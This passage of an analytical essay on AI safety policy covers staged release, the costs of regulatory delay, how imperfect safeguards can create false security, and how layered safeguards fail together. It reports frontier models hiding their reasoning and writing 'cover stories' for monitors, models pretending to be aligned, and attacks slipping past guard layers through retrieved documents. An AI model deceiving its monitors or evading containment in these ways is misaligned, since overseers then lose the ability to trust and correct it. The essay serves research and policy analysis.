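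When a danger appears only in use, a developer can still begin with a small release. In the previous section's example, deploying at once brought a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, so it was worth 5 on average. Waiting a year for a gain of 6 was worth 5.7 with a perfect test and 1 without a test.

Now suppose no test can reveal the danger, but a year of use by a tenth of the customers will. If the system is safe, the developer gains 1 from the trial and 5.4 from releasing it to everyone else a year later, or 6.4 in total. If it is dangerous, the developer gains 1 and loses 10 in the trial, and does not release it more widely. The average gain is (0.95 × 6.4) − (0.05 × 9) = 5.63, which is better than deploying to everybody at once and almost as good as a perfect laboratory test.

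The small release works because a trial a tenth of the size does a tenth of the damage. If even a small trial could cause the full loss of 100, for instance because criminals need only one copy of a model, the average falls to (0.95 × 6.4) − (0.05 × 99) = 1.13. The small release would be hardly better than waiting and learning nothing.

### What delay costs

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting for a safer machine comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study of automated cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They compared allowing companies to sell automated cars when the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They simulated road deaths under each policy over several decades, using many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve.

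Over the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions explored, and in many of them early release saved hundreds of thousands.

Most of the benefit in the model comes later, because automated cars keep improving after release and are already common by the time they are very safe. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated cars had done a tenth of the driving and been only 10% safer than human drivers, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths.

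The result therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public continuing to accept them. Kalra and Groves recognised that people may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from human drivers, and a few early crashes could set the technology back by years. Their method also suits cars unusually well, because the death rate for human drivers provides a baseline and one crash kills only a few people, so engineers can learn from it before there are many more. Nobody has a similar baseline for a model that might help a terrorist make a pathogen, for example.

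Economists have also tried to measure the losses caused by past delays. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, and Congress responded in 1962 by tightening US drug law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also required them to prove that it worked, and it stopped them from selling a drug just because the regulator had not objected in time.

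In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the law's effects. He used data from before 1962 to work out how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then calculated how many would have appeared afterwards without the law. Companies had introduced about 40 new compounds a year before the law but introduced only about 16 a year after it, less than half of what he had predicted. He found few ineffective drugs among those sold before 1962, so he thought the law had saved patients little money. He estimated that, overall, the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

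Later research gave reasons to doubt that the law caused the whole decline. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. The difference still leaves a substantial effect for regulation, though a smaller one than Peltzman estimated.

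Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs has held up less well. The 1962 law led to a review of medicines already on sale, and by 1984 regulators had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman did not count as new drugs, so the figures do not directly contradict his. But they suggest that patients had been buying many medicines that did not work, and that ordinary experience had been slow to expose them.

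### What would replace prior approval

People who would let companies act first still need a way to make those companies careful. They usually combine liability, insurance, incident reports and the power to withdraw a dangerous product.

They disagree about liability. Wildavsky liked the traditional rule, which required an injured person to prove that somebody was at fault, because courts could fit the remedy to each case. He thought strict liability had turned the courts into another kind of regulator. Doctors ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves, and towns spent money on insurance that they could have spent on safety. Yet fault is especially hard for people harmed by AI to prove. Short pointed out that the courts had also done a poor job with injuries that take years to appear.

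Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a case where correction worked. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. But a government can take away a licence only if it required one, so the self-driving companies were learning from experience under a light form of prior approval.

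Correction has worked less well for social media, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. After a car crash, investigators can usually say which company's product failed, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Incident reports are less useful when harm is hard to recognise. Developers also cannot recall open-weight models.

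Insurance might work better than any of these, because an insurer loses money when its customers are careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can make companies safer by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more, refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards, and funding safety research. But a company takes less care once somebody else will pay for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and they don't always. Some insurers have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information and tick boxes to avoid lawsuits.

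Trout expects insurers to add little where harm is small or falls on a company's own customers, who can already switch to a competitor. Insurers could add much more where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders. Frontier AI is such a case, since developers are racing for market share and their founders tend to be optimistic.

But standard policies typically exclude catastrophes, so Trout does not think the market will provide this discipline without government intervention. He suggests a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a specialist insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer of its own. A broad requirement to insure against all AI harm would work less well. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his research.

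His proposal is a control that applies before harm occurs, though its purpose is to make liability work. Like liability, it has an upper limit, because no insurer could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

### Using policy to speed up the evidence

Bommasani and Narayanan also belong to a larger group of AI researchers and policy scholars who take a middle position. They agree that AI policy should follow the evidence, but they don't want governments to wait passively for it, because policy can help produce evidence sooner.

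This group wants governments to encourage developers to test models before release and to work with outside testers, who would disclose whether the developer paid them and how much access they had. Developers would have to publish more about their safety practices. Governments would monitor harm after deployment, a subject on which the large companies disclose especially little. Governments would also protect independent researchers, who now risk losing their accounts or being sued if they try to get around a model's safeguards. In 2024, 350 researchers signed a letter asking for that protection.

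The group wants evidence about marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. It also suggests that governments agree in advance on what they will do if particular evidence appears. People who expect AI to enable biological attacks next year and people who think it never will can both accept a rule that takes effect only if tests show the danger.

These proposals look a lot like the process rules that Casper and colleagues support, so the two sides could probably pass a law together. They would disagree about what to do if the evidence remained unclear. Someone would still have to decide whether a developer could release a model before better tests were available.

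### An accident too large to learn from

Trial and error works only if someone survives the error to learn from it. Wildavsky recognized this ten years before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Thierer makes a similar exception for catastrophic harm. The argument is less about this principle than about whether AI falls under the exception.

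Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI pursuing the wrong goal a "speculative" risk, because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers thought it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then removed the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI catastrophe have no comparable basis, so governments should not use them to justify restrictions that reasonable people reject.

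Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail early. A company would not put an AI in charge of something important until it had performed well in less important work, and a robot that robbed a shop because its owner had told it to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be switched off. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes its orders too literally, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well only while people are watching. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. However, if the first failure was catastrophic, a company could not find out by trial and error whether they were right.

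Resilience can still make a very large accident less likely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that many of the most extreme scenarios involve an engineered pathogen or another technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Governments could monitor the equipment needed to make these technologies, which would also hinder human terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures against biological weapons.

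This monitoring has to begin before the first attack to be useful, though. It is an early control on laboratories and their suppliers rather than on AI developers, and it would not help against an AI that caused harm by persuading people.

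## The case that an imperfect safeguard can be worse than none

A filter that stops half of the attacks on an AI system halves the damage if nobody uses the system more, watches it less or drops a better plan because the filter exists. Some critics think people do all of these things, and that a weak safeguard can therefore leave society in more danger than having none.

### Who makes the argument

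Some of these critics want no high-stakes deployment until the safeguards are adequate. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a government should not use an algorithm it cannot trust, even if a person checks each decision. Mills describes insiders who take a similar view of frontier AI and want AI companies to stop training new models. They think a weak safeguard is dangerous because it removes the reason to wait.

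Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation can do as much harm as none by making the industry's existing behaviour look legitimate. All three work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They feared a federal law that would require developers to publish some information but stop states from demanding more. They prefer compulsory testing before deployment and outright bans on the worst uses.

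Governor Gavin Newsom of California also used this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have made developers of advanced models write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general, and keep the ability to switch their models off. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

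Newsom was right that the bill had a gap, but the veto didn't fill it. SB 53, which California passed a year later, also concentrates on large developers. False confidence justifies a veto only if that confidence would have done more harm than the bill would have prevented.

### How total risk can rise

An imperfect safeguard can be worse than none most directly when it enables a deployment that would not otherwise happen. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. If legislators would have refused permission without the review, the safeguard helped make possible every wrongful arrest that the reviewer fails to catch.

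A safeguard may also lead people who already use a system to take more risks with it. A programmer who used to read every line of an AI agent's code might stop once the company installs a security scanner. How strongly people react this way is an empirical question.

Overseers may also pay less attention. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of a system's dangerous outputs, so 20 in every 100 get through. The company then adds a filter that stops 70%, and the reviewer, who trusts the filter, now catches only 20% of the rest. Of every 100 dangerous outputs, 30 pass the filter and 24 of those pass the reviewer, four more than got through before the filter was added. If the reviewer had stayed as careful as before, only six would have got through.

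A weak measure can also take support away from a stronger one. Brennan and colleagues cite the Washington law as an example. In 2019, when many campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington then passed its law, with Microsoft's backing, which called for optional audits and consultation. This effect is hard to prove even where it seems likely, because nobody can show that a ban would have passed otherwise.

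Finally, a safeguard may prevent the small failures that serve as warnings without preventing large ones. Imagine a system that causes 20 minor incidents a year and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A filter stops 19 of the minor incidents but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. The operator now sees one incident a year and may conclude that the system is 20 times safer. The filter also removes most of the incidents that a policy of learning from mistakes relies on.

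Something like this may be happening with frontier models. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" that satisfies the people monitoring them. If developers train away the bad behaviour they can see, much of what remains could be hidden.

### The break-even condition

The residual risk formula shows how much extra use it takes to cancel a safeguard's benefit. If the safeguard stops a share e of the harm and use grows by a factor g, expected harm becomes g(1 − e) times what it was without the safeguard. It falls only when

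g(1 − e) < 1

This is why it took a tenfold rise in use to cancel out the 90% safeguard in the earlier example. Smaller increases cancel out weaker safeguards. A safeguard that stops 10% of harm loses its whole benefit once use grows by about 11%, while one that stops 99% can withstand almost a hundredfold increase.

Mistakes about e can greatly increase risk. A company that believes its safeguard stops 99% of harm might expand use 50-fold and expect the risk to halve, since 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the safeguard really stops 90%, the risk rises fivefold, since 50 × 0.1 = 5.

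The condition does not help when the alternative was no deployment. An undeployed system would have caused no harm, so any risk that remains with the safeguard in place is an increase. The deployment may still be worthwhile if its benefits are large enough, but its supporters would have to defend it on those benefits and could not claim that the safeguard had made anyone safer than before.

### Green on human oversight

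Green studied 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as programs that help judges assess defendants or help social workers decide which families to investigate. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having somebody click to approve. Fourteen emphasise that staff may overrule the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

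Green then compared these policies with research on how people behave. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges overruled algorithms, but often to detain people whom the algorithms had recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, persisted even when people had training and explicit instructions to check. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of their algorithm's errors.

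The false confidence is clearest in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of a man named Loomis because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. The program is useful to courts only if it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court's worries about its errors and biases remain.

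Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officials who choose a bad system have less reason to improve it if its users will take the blame for its mistakes.

Green wants an agency to publish a written case for each algorithm before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then to win public approval. Governments could still use both algorithms and human oversight under his proposal. His research is good evidence that oversight is weaker than the policies assume. Whether oversight raised total harm also depends on how many of these algorithms governments would have rejected without the promise of it, which is much harder to find out.

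The European Union has since put human oversight into its AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it. Telling people to stay alert is a weak remedy if the bias survives training. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. Such experiments would supply the evidence Green asked for, but they require considerable expertise.

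*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to think the problem will get worse. It cites a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person, but improved it where the person was better. A human check may therefore become less useful as AI improves. However, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they occasionally prevented a disaster.

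### A race in which better safety brings more danger

Rivalry can make a safeguard backfire even when nobody has false confidence. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how, using a mathematical model of two states racing to use a powerful new technology.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level each turn. On every turn, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning the race but also carries the greatest danger of a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any danger, which gives states a reason to wait.

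The winner's payoff is 0, and a disaster gives each side −1. The loser's payoff is between 0 and −1, and Stafford and colleagues call the size of this loss enmity. The more two states dislike and fear each other, the closer losing is to being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one state is at level 2, its rival is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Deploying the most powerful version carries a 21% chance of disaster, and deploying a version one level weaker carries a 5% chance. In the safest equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing its own plan), both states wait while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up at level 2, both deploy the weaker version.

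If researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% and the model's other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. This happens because, once the danger of that version falls below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy their most powerful versions immediately. Further safety research would then help, but even if it cut the danger to 5%, the lowest value in this example, the chance of disaster would still be slightly over 5%.

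The result depends on the rivals initially holding back from the most powerful version. If they would use it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk. Bitter enemies are more likely to use it anyway, so safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals. Stafford and colleagues prove the result for two evenly matched states, provided that the weaker version is fairly safe and moderately effective. For a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations. They find the same pattern when there are more than two racers, when no level is perfectly safe, and when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it.

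Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using because of the danger of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in safety might persuade these powers to use the weapons while much of the danger remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

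This is a theory about states, with no data on how often such a reversal happens. It applies to AI companies only if they are holding models back because of the danger. Some apparently are, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have models they have struggled to make safe enough to release. A partial fix could lead to a release.

### Safetywashing

Developers often compare models using benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of about two dozen chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

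The rankings were often similar. The correlation with ability was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. The average correlation between two ordinary ability tests was only 67.5%. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get higher safety scores and advertise them as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

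Not every benchmark had this problem. Scores on three bias tests correlated fairly weakly with ability, and more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, even if scores on the test correlate highly with capability. But a more capable model can also do more damage if misused, so a higher score on one of these tests could come with a greater danger that the test doesn't measure.

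Later studies found more ways to misread a safety score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, while just two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks a model whether the recorded actions of AI agents are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. They also found that different benchmarks ranked the same models differently. The small model Llama 3.1 8B came first of 18 on a test of harmful tasks but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless.

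### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

According to Mills, some people favour an internal-only policy, under which AI companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built with them. This is a partial safeguard because it prevents a criminal outside the company from using the model directly but does not prevent the model from evading the company's own controls. Mills's sources said the most advanced models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

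The Anthropic spokesperson who denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe also said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases do less to address worries about internal use.

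The break-even condition applies here too. Suppose 60% of the expected harm from a public release would come from outsiders and 40% from use inside the company. Keeping the model internal would remove the 60%. But if the company then felt free to use the model two and a half times as much for its own work, the remaining 40% would grow to 100%, leaving the total expected harm unchanged. Companies have good reason to use these models heavily because they are especially strong at AI research. Fewer outsiders would also be able to notice early signs of trouble.

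People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether an internal-only policy is safer. It may well be safer than public release, but staff who want to stop training are comparing it with having no such model, and any remaining risk is an increase over that.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the fault lies in overclaiming rather than in the safeguard. A benchmark that measures one danger well is useful until somebody presents it as proof of general safety. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark specify what it leaves out, which only 34% of those they reviewed did. Wang and colleagues want developers to report each score with what it measures and how they calculated it.

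Honest labels should help, but people do not always read them. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had used part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had presented that part only as a comparison for the real test. The Wisconsin court required a list of concerns to accompany COMPAS scores, but Green doubted that the list would make judges use the scores well. Better labels would not change the outcome of the race that Stafford and colleagues describe, because both states already know exactly how dangerous the technology is.

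Another reply is that deployment may go ahead either way. If so, refusing an imperfect safeguard only removes the protection. Let q be the chance that a system would be in use without the safeguard. The safeguard then reduces expected harm when g(1 − e) < q. If it stops 90% of harm and does not increase use, it is worth having when the chance of unprotected deployment is above 10%. If it stops only half of the harm, that chance must exceed 50%.

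The critics are most likely to be right when a public agency needs legal permission to use an algorithm. A promise of human oversight may decide whether the agency gets that permission, so q could be low and Green's warning is serious. AI companies that compete with each other and need nobody's permission are more likely to deploy even without a safeguard, so q is probably high and even a mediocre safeguard may reduce the risk.

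The complaint that weak rules are for show can also be too broad. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that many criticisms of AI bills would apply to any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. Brennan and colleagues object more specifically to a federal law that blocks stricter state laws, but Congress could address this by leaving out the clause that blocks them. A weak rule also doesn't always prevent a stronger one. Congress tightened an existing drug law in 1962, although it took the thalidomide disaster to make it act.

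## How much partial safeguards protect, and when they fail together

Whether a mediocre safeguard is worth having depends partly on how much harm it stops. Developers try to stop more of it by using several safeguards at once, an approach called defence in depth. This works very well if the safeguards fail on different occasions, but hardly at all if they fail together.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

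Nuclear power is the usual example of defence in depth. A plant has reliable equipment, systems that detect faults, and emergency plans in case both fail. The best-known image of the idea comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in complicated organisations. He compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese, where the holes are the conditions in which it fails. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next normally stops it, so an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

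In Reason's model, the holes open, close and move. A tired operator may open one for a few hours, and a repair may close another. Others result from decisions designers or managers made years earlier, such as where to put a piece of equipment. One such decision can put a hole in the same place in several slices.

### The arithmetic of layers

A layer's miss rate is the share of dangerous events it lets through. If layers fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely, their combined miss rate is the product of their separate rates. Three layers that each miss 10% together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A fourth such layer would reduce this to 0.01%.

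Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause that defeats all three. The shared cause lets through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of dangerous events, and each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own:

combined miss rate ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.09)³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 ≈ 1.1%

The combined rate of 1.07% is still far better than one layer's 10%, but about ten times worse than the simple product. Adding more layers barely helps. A fourth reduces the rate to 1.01%, and even ten leave it at 1%, because each new layer can reduce only the 0.07% that does not come from the shared cause. Halving the chance of the shared cause would do much more, cutting the combined rate to about 0.6%.

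Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the general rule. If γ is the chance of the shared cause, and ε₁ to εₙ are the layers' miss rates when it is absent, then

combined miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

As layers are added, the product shrinks towards zero and the overall miss rate approaches γ. A developer therefore cannot demonstrate a miss rate below γ by improving the individual layers. It has to reduce γ, for example by using layers that do not share training data, an underlying model or a supplier.

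Multiplying the layers' miss rates also works only for dangers that every layer can detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Three layers stop 60%, 70% and 50% of malicious requests that a user types in, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. When the malicious instruction is in a document that the system retrieves, 42% get through the same layers, mainly because the second layer checks what users type and seldom checks the document.

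### Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling it for days. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan could power this cooling from the electricity grid or from 13 emergency diesel generators, with batteries to run instruments and valves if both failed.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high struck the plant. Its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. The flood left only one of the 13 generators able to supply power. It also disabled seawater cooling pumps and the batteries at some of the reactors, and three reactor cores melted.

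The generators were good protection against ordinary breakdowns. If each failed to start one time in 50 for unrelated reasons, the chance of 12 failing together would be too small to matter. But most of them stood in basements near the sea, where a large enough flood could disable them all. The risk of losing them together was therefore close to the risk of such a flood, and a 14th generator in another basement would have done almost nothing to reduce it.

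Diversity among the backup generators helped only where it extended to everything a generator depended on. A few generators stood above the basements and were cooled by air instead of seawater. Most of these survived the flood but were useless because the switchgear that distributed their power was underwater. Only the one at reactor 6 still had working switchgear, and operators used that generator to save reactors 5 and 6.

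Nuclear engineers responded by planning for the loss of all built-in power supplies, whatever the cause. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for this, and the industry bought portable pumps and generators that staff can connect by hand. Plants keep them in protected places away from the main equipment, and two national depots can send more. Japan created a new regulator, which told plants to prepare for larger tsunamis, fit watertight doors and keep mobile power supplies on high ground. These measures make a single flood less likely to disable several safeguards at once, and add backups that the same flood is less likely to reach.

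Better foresight might have prevented the Fukushima disaster. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences by 2011. AI developers have less information to plan with, because nobody has a comparable list of the events that could defeat all their safeguards at once.

### Alignment techniques that may share weaknesses

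Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to start such a list for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They point out that if ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failure and failed independently, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. If the techniques always failed together, that chance would be 10%, the same as with a single technique.

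They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, then judged from the research literature which conditions would defeat which techniques. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai concluded that the same five conditions could defeat all three:

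- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

They found a more promising pair in AI debate, where two systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty. Debate could expose a model that pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss. Debate relies on checking being easier than doing, while representation engineering does not. Together they cover every condition on the list except the last.

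Scientist AI, a technique for building systems that would answer questions without pursuing goals, avoids most of the conditions. However, Dung and Mai expect these systems to be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have good reason not to use the technique.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning alone, and they call the work exploratory. They did not run the techniques together or measure how often they fail, and nobody knows whether debate works in practice or can be combined with current training. We also can't infer much about risk from a shared weakness without estimating how likely the condition that triggers it is. They left out monitoring, safety tests and governance controls, which are among the layers most likely to fail for different reasons. Their table is useful for deciding which combinations to test, but it can't be used to set a value for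 γ.

### Measured joint failures

Experiments in 2026 began to measure how much partial safeguards protect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for suspicious patterns in the text of a proposed action. The others were AI models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they were supposed to block.

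| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Predicted if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, n = ln(combined miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean miss rate). For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added less than a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together equaled about two layers. Improving one safeguard did not always improve the combination. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

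The rules probably performed better here than they would in use, because their developers had used many of the test actions to write or correct them, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get around them. The rules missed 53% of a set of less familiar actions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, included attackers who adapted to each defence. They put seven safeguards around a small, older chatbot and used an automated attack that succeeded on 74% of harmful requests when the model was unprotected. One safeguard, a separate AI model that classified requests and answers, reduced this to 3% by itself. All seven together reduced it to about 2%, too small an improvement over the classifier alone for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

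Without that classifier, the other six safeguards together still let through 57% of the harmful requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had tested the six separately, only 47% of the harmful requests got past every one, so separate tests made the combination look safer than it was. Separate tests also underestimated how often all seven safeguards together would refuse a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The predicted rate was 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%.

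Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the overlap arose because some harmful answers are easier to get from the model than others, whichever safeguard is used. If so, replacing a safeguard with a very different one might remove less of the shared risk than Yang's results suggest.

AI systems may also repeat each other's mistakes when they write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed in the same way. If a company uses one AI model to write code, a second to review it and a third to test it, all three may miss the same mistakes. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the protections around AI agents fail independently enough for defence in depth to provide real assurance.

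### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models, since users can remove most other safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the training data for terms associated with biological threats and removed the documents that contained several of them, which were 8–9% of the total. In a less strict version, a small AI model reviewed some of the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

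O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models, which had material removed from their training data, did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and no worse on unrelated subjects. They then retrained the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, which the University of Oxford (2025) equates to as many as 25,000 scientific papers. Existing safeguards added after training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

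Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gave it, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. But none of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it such information.

Newer studies suggest that the protection wears off sooner. In *DETER* (2026), which used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in, a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. Another method, which suppressed the knowledge during training, lasted for roughly 2 million tokens. The 100,000 figure is far below the earlier 300 million, but the experiments differed in subject, model size and test. *DETER* measured how well a model predicted medical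 text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer hard questions.

Filtering has also had mixed results in protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at virus-related tasks but not at others, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, concluded in October 2026 that this filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand retraining.

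Theory also gives a reason for caution. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that perfect filtering guarantees a model has learned nothing from the removed documents, but does not determine how quickly the model could learn from them later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, though it warns that very large models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Filtering looks like an inexpensive and useful layer of protection, but its value for an open-weight model is much less certain because an attacker can take as long as necessary to retrain a copy.

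### Anthropic's classifiers

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can check every conversation. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that detect and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and is not allowed.

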